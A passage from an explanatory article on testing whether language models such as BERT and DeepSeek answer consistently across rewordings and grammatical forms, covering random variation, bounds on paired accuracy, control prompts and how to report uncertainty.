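| Llama 3 8B | 66.8 | 100 | −33.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.6 | 67.0 | −5.4 |

Most of DeepSeek's disagreement was random variation, although the first column alone makes the two models look about equally sensitive to wording. The researchers add that a small difference doesn't prove such a model is stable, because when its outputs already disagree often on repetition, rewording can't lower agreement much further. Among results with high enough agreement on repetition, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18 points for coherence and 6 for factual accuracy.

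These findings are compatible with those of Hua and colleagues. Their grader was given the right answer, which makes the task much easier than judging a statement unaided, and its verdicts mostly agreed with people's. Hua and colleagues also varied the instructions around a question, while the studies that found more inconsistency reworded the question itself. Better scoring can remove much of the variation in average accuracy while a smaller but real inconsistency remains on individual questions.

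### What separate scores leave open

Reporting one accuracy for each form can't settle how consistent a model is. Suppose a model scores 95% in the singular and 94% in the plural. Its errors, 5% and 6% of the items, may all overlap, in which case it is right in both forms for 94% of the items. If they don't overlap at all, it fails at least once on 11% and is right in both for 89%. In general, if a model has accuracies $a_1, \dots, a_k$ in $k$ forms, the share of items it gets right in every form must satisfy

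$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i - (k-1)\Big) \;\le\; p_{\text{all}} \;\le\; \min_i a_i$$

and the share it gets right in at least one form must satisfy

$$\max_i a_i \;\le\; p_{\text{any}} \;\le\; \min\Big(1,\ \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i\Big)$$

The limits are close together for accurate models with few forms, and far apart otherwise:

| Accuracy in each form | Right in every form | Right in at least one |
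|---|---|---|
| 95% and 94% | 89% to 94% | 95% to 100% |
| 67.5% and 44.1% (BERT) | 12% to 44% | 67.5% to 100% |
| 95% in each of five forms | 75% to 95% | 95% to 100% |
| 90% in each of ten forms | 0% to 90% | 90% to 100% |

BERT's paired accuracy of 36.6% is in the upper part of its range, but the separate scores could not have shown this. The net fall of 23 points was also compatible with a changed result on anywhere from 23% to 88% of the nouns, and the actual figure was 38%. The last row shows that even a model with 90% accuracy in every form might not answer a single item correctly in all ten forms.

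### What a sound test reports

Each weak point in the three-step argument needs its own evidence. Researchers can support the claim that the forms are equivalent by having people complete the same prompts and reporting how often their answers match. They can also test several sentence patterns in case one is bad. Lin warns that researchers can easily try dozens of prompts and report only the one with a striking result, so they should list every pattern they tried.

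A model can answer correctly in both forms through association alone, so researchers should report scores for a control prompt and for a change of meaning, such as negation, alongside paired accuracy. If the model's answers vary at random, researchers should also repeat identical prompts.

*RoParQ* consists of questions on which a model had already done better with some wordings than with others. That makes it useful for comparing models, but a failure rate from it would exaggerate how often rewording causes failures in general.

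Finally, a report should give the uncertainty of the fall. BERT's fall, calculated from the paired counts, was 23 points, with a 95% interval of about 19 to 28. The interval should probably be wider because the nouns share so few categories. Bellibatlu and colleagues had a similar problem with models from the same company. When they grouped the models by company, their standard errors became 1.4 to 1.6 times as large, and only two of their four main effects, rather than all four, clearly exceeded the size they had set as meaningful. They also calculated the smallest effect each comparison could have detected. The measured effect was smaller than this in 36 of 87 comparisons, and they call those results uninformative rather than evidence of stability.

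Different results support different claims:

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the one form tested | The model can produce the answer from this wording | Whether it can do so from any other |
| Right in one form, wrong in an equivalent one | The model's success depends on wording | Whether it lacks the fact or fails to use it |
| Right in every form, but no better than with the control prompt | The model associates the two words | Whether it represents the relation between them |
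| Right in every form, with the same answer after a change of meaning | The model's answer is stable | Whether it takes account of the rest of the sentence |
| Right in every form, well above the control, and different when the meaning changes | The model's knowledge extends across the forms tested | How it does with other forms and rarer words |
| Wrong in one wording | This wording doesn't elicit the answer | Whether another would |
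| Wrong in many wordings that people answer easily, by direct probabilities too | The model probably lacks the fact or can seldom use it | Whether a better method would find it |

Failure with one wording doesn't show that a model lacks a capability. In the open-vocabulary test, BERT succeeded with plurals about ten times as often when the wording was "such as" as when it was "are". Someone who had tried only "is a" and "are" might have concluded that BERT knew almost nothing about categories in the plural.
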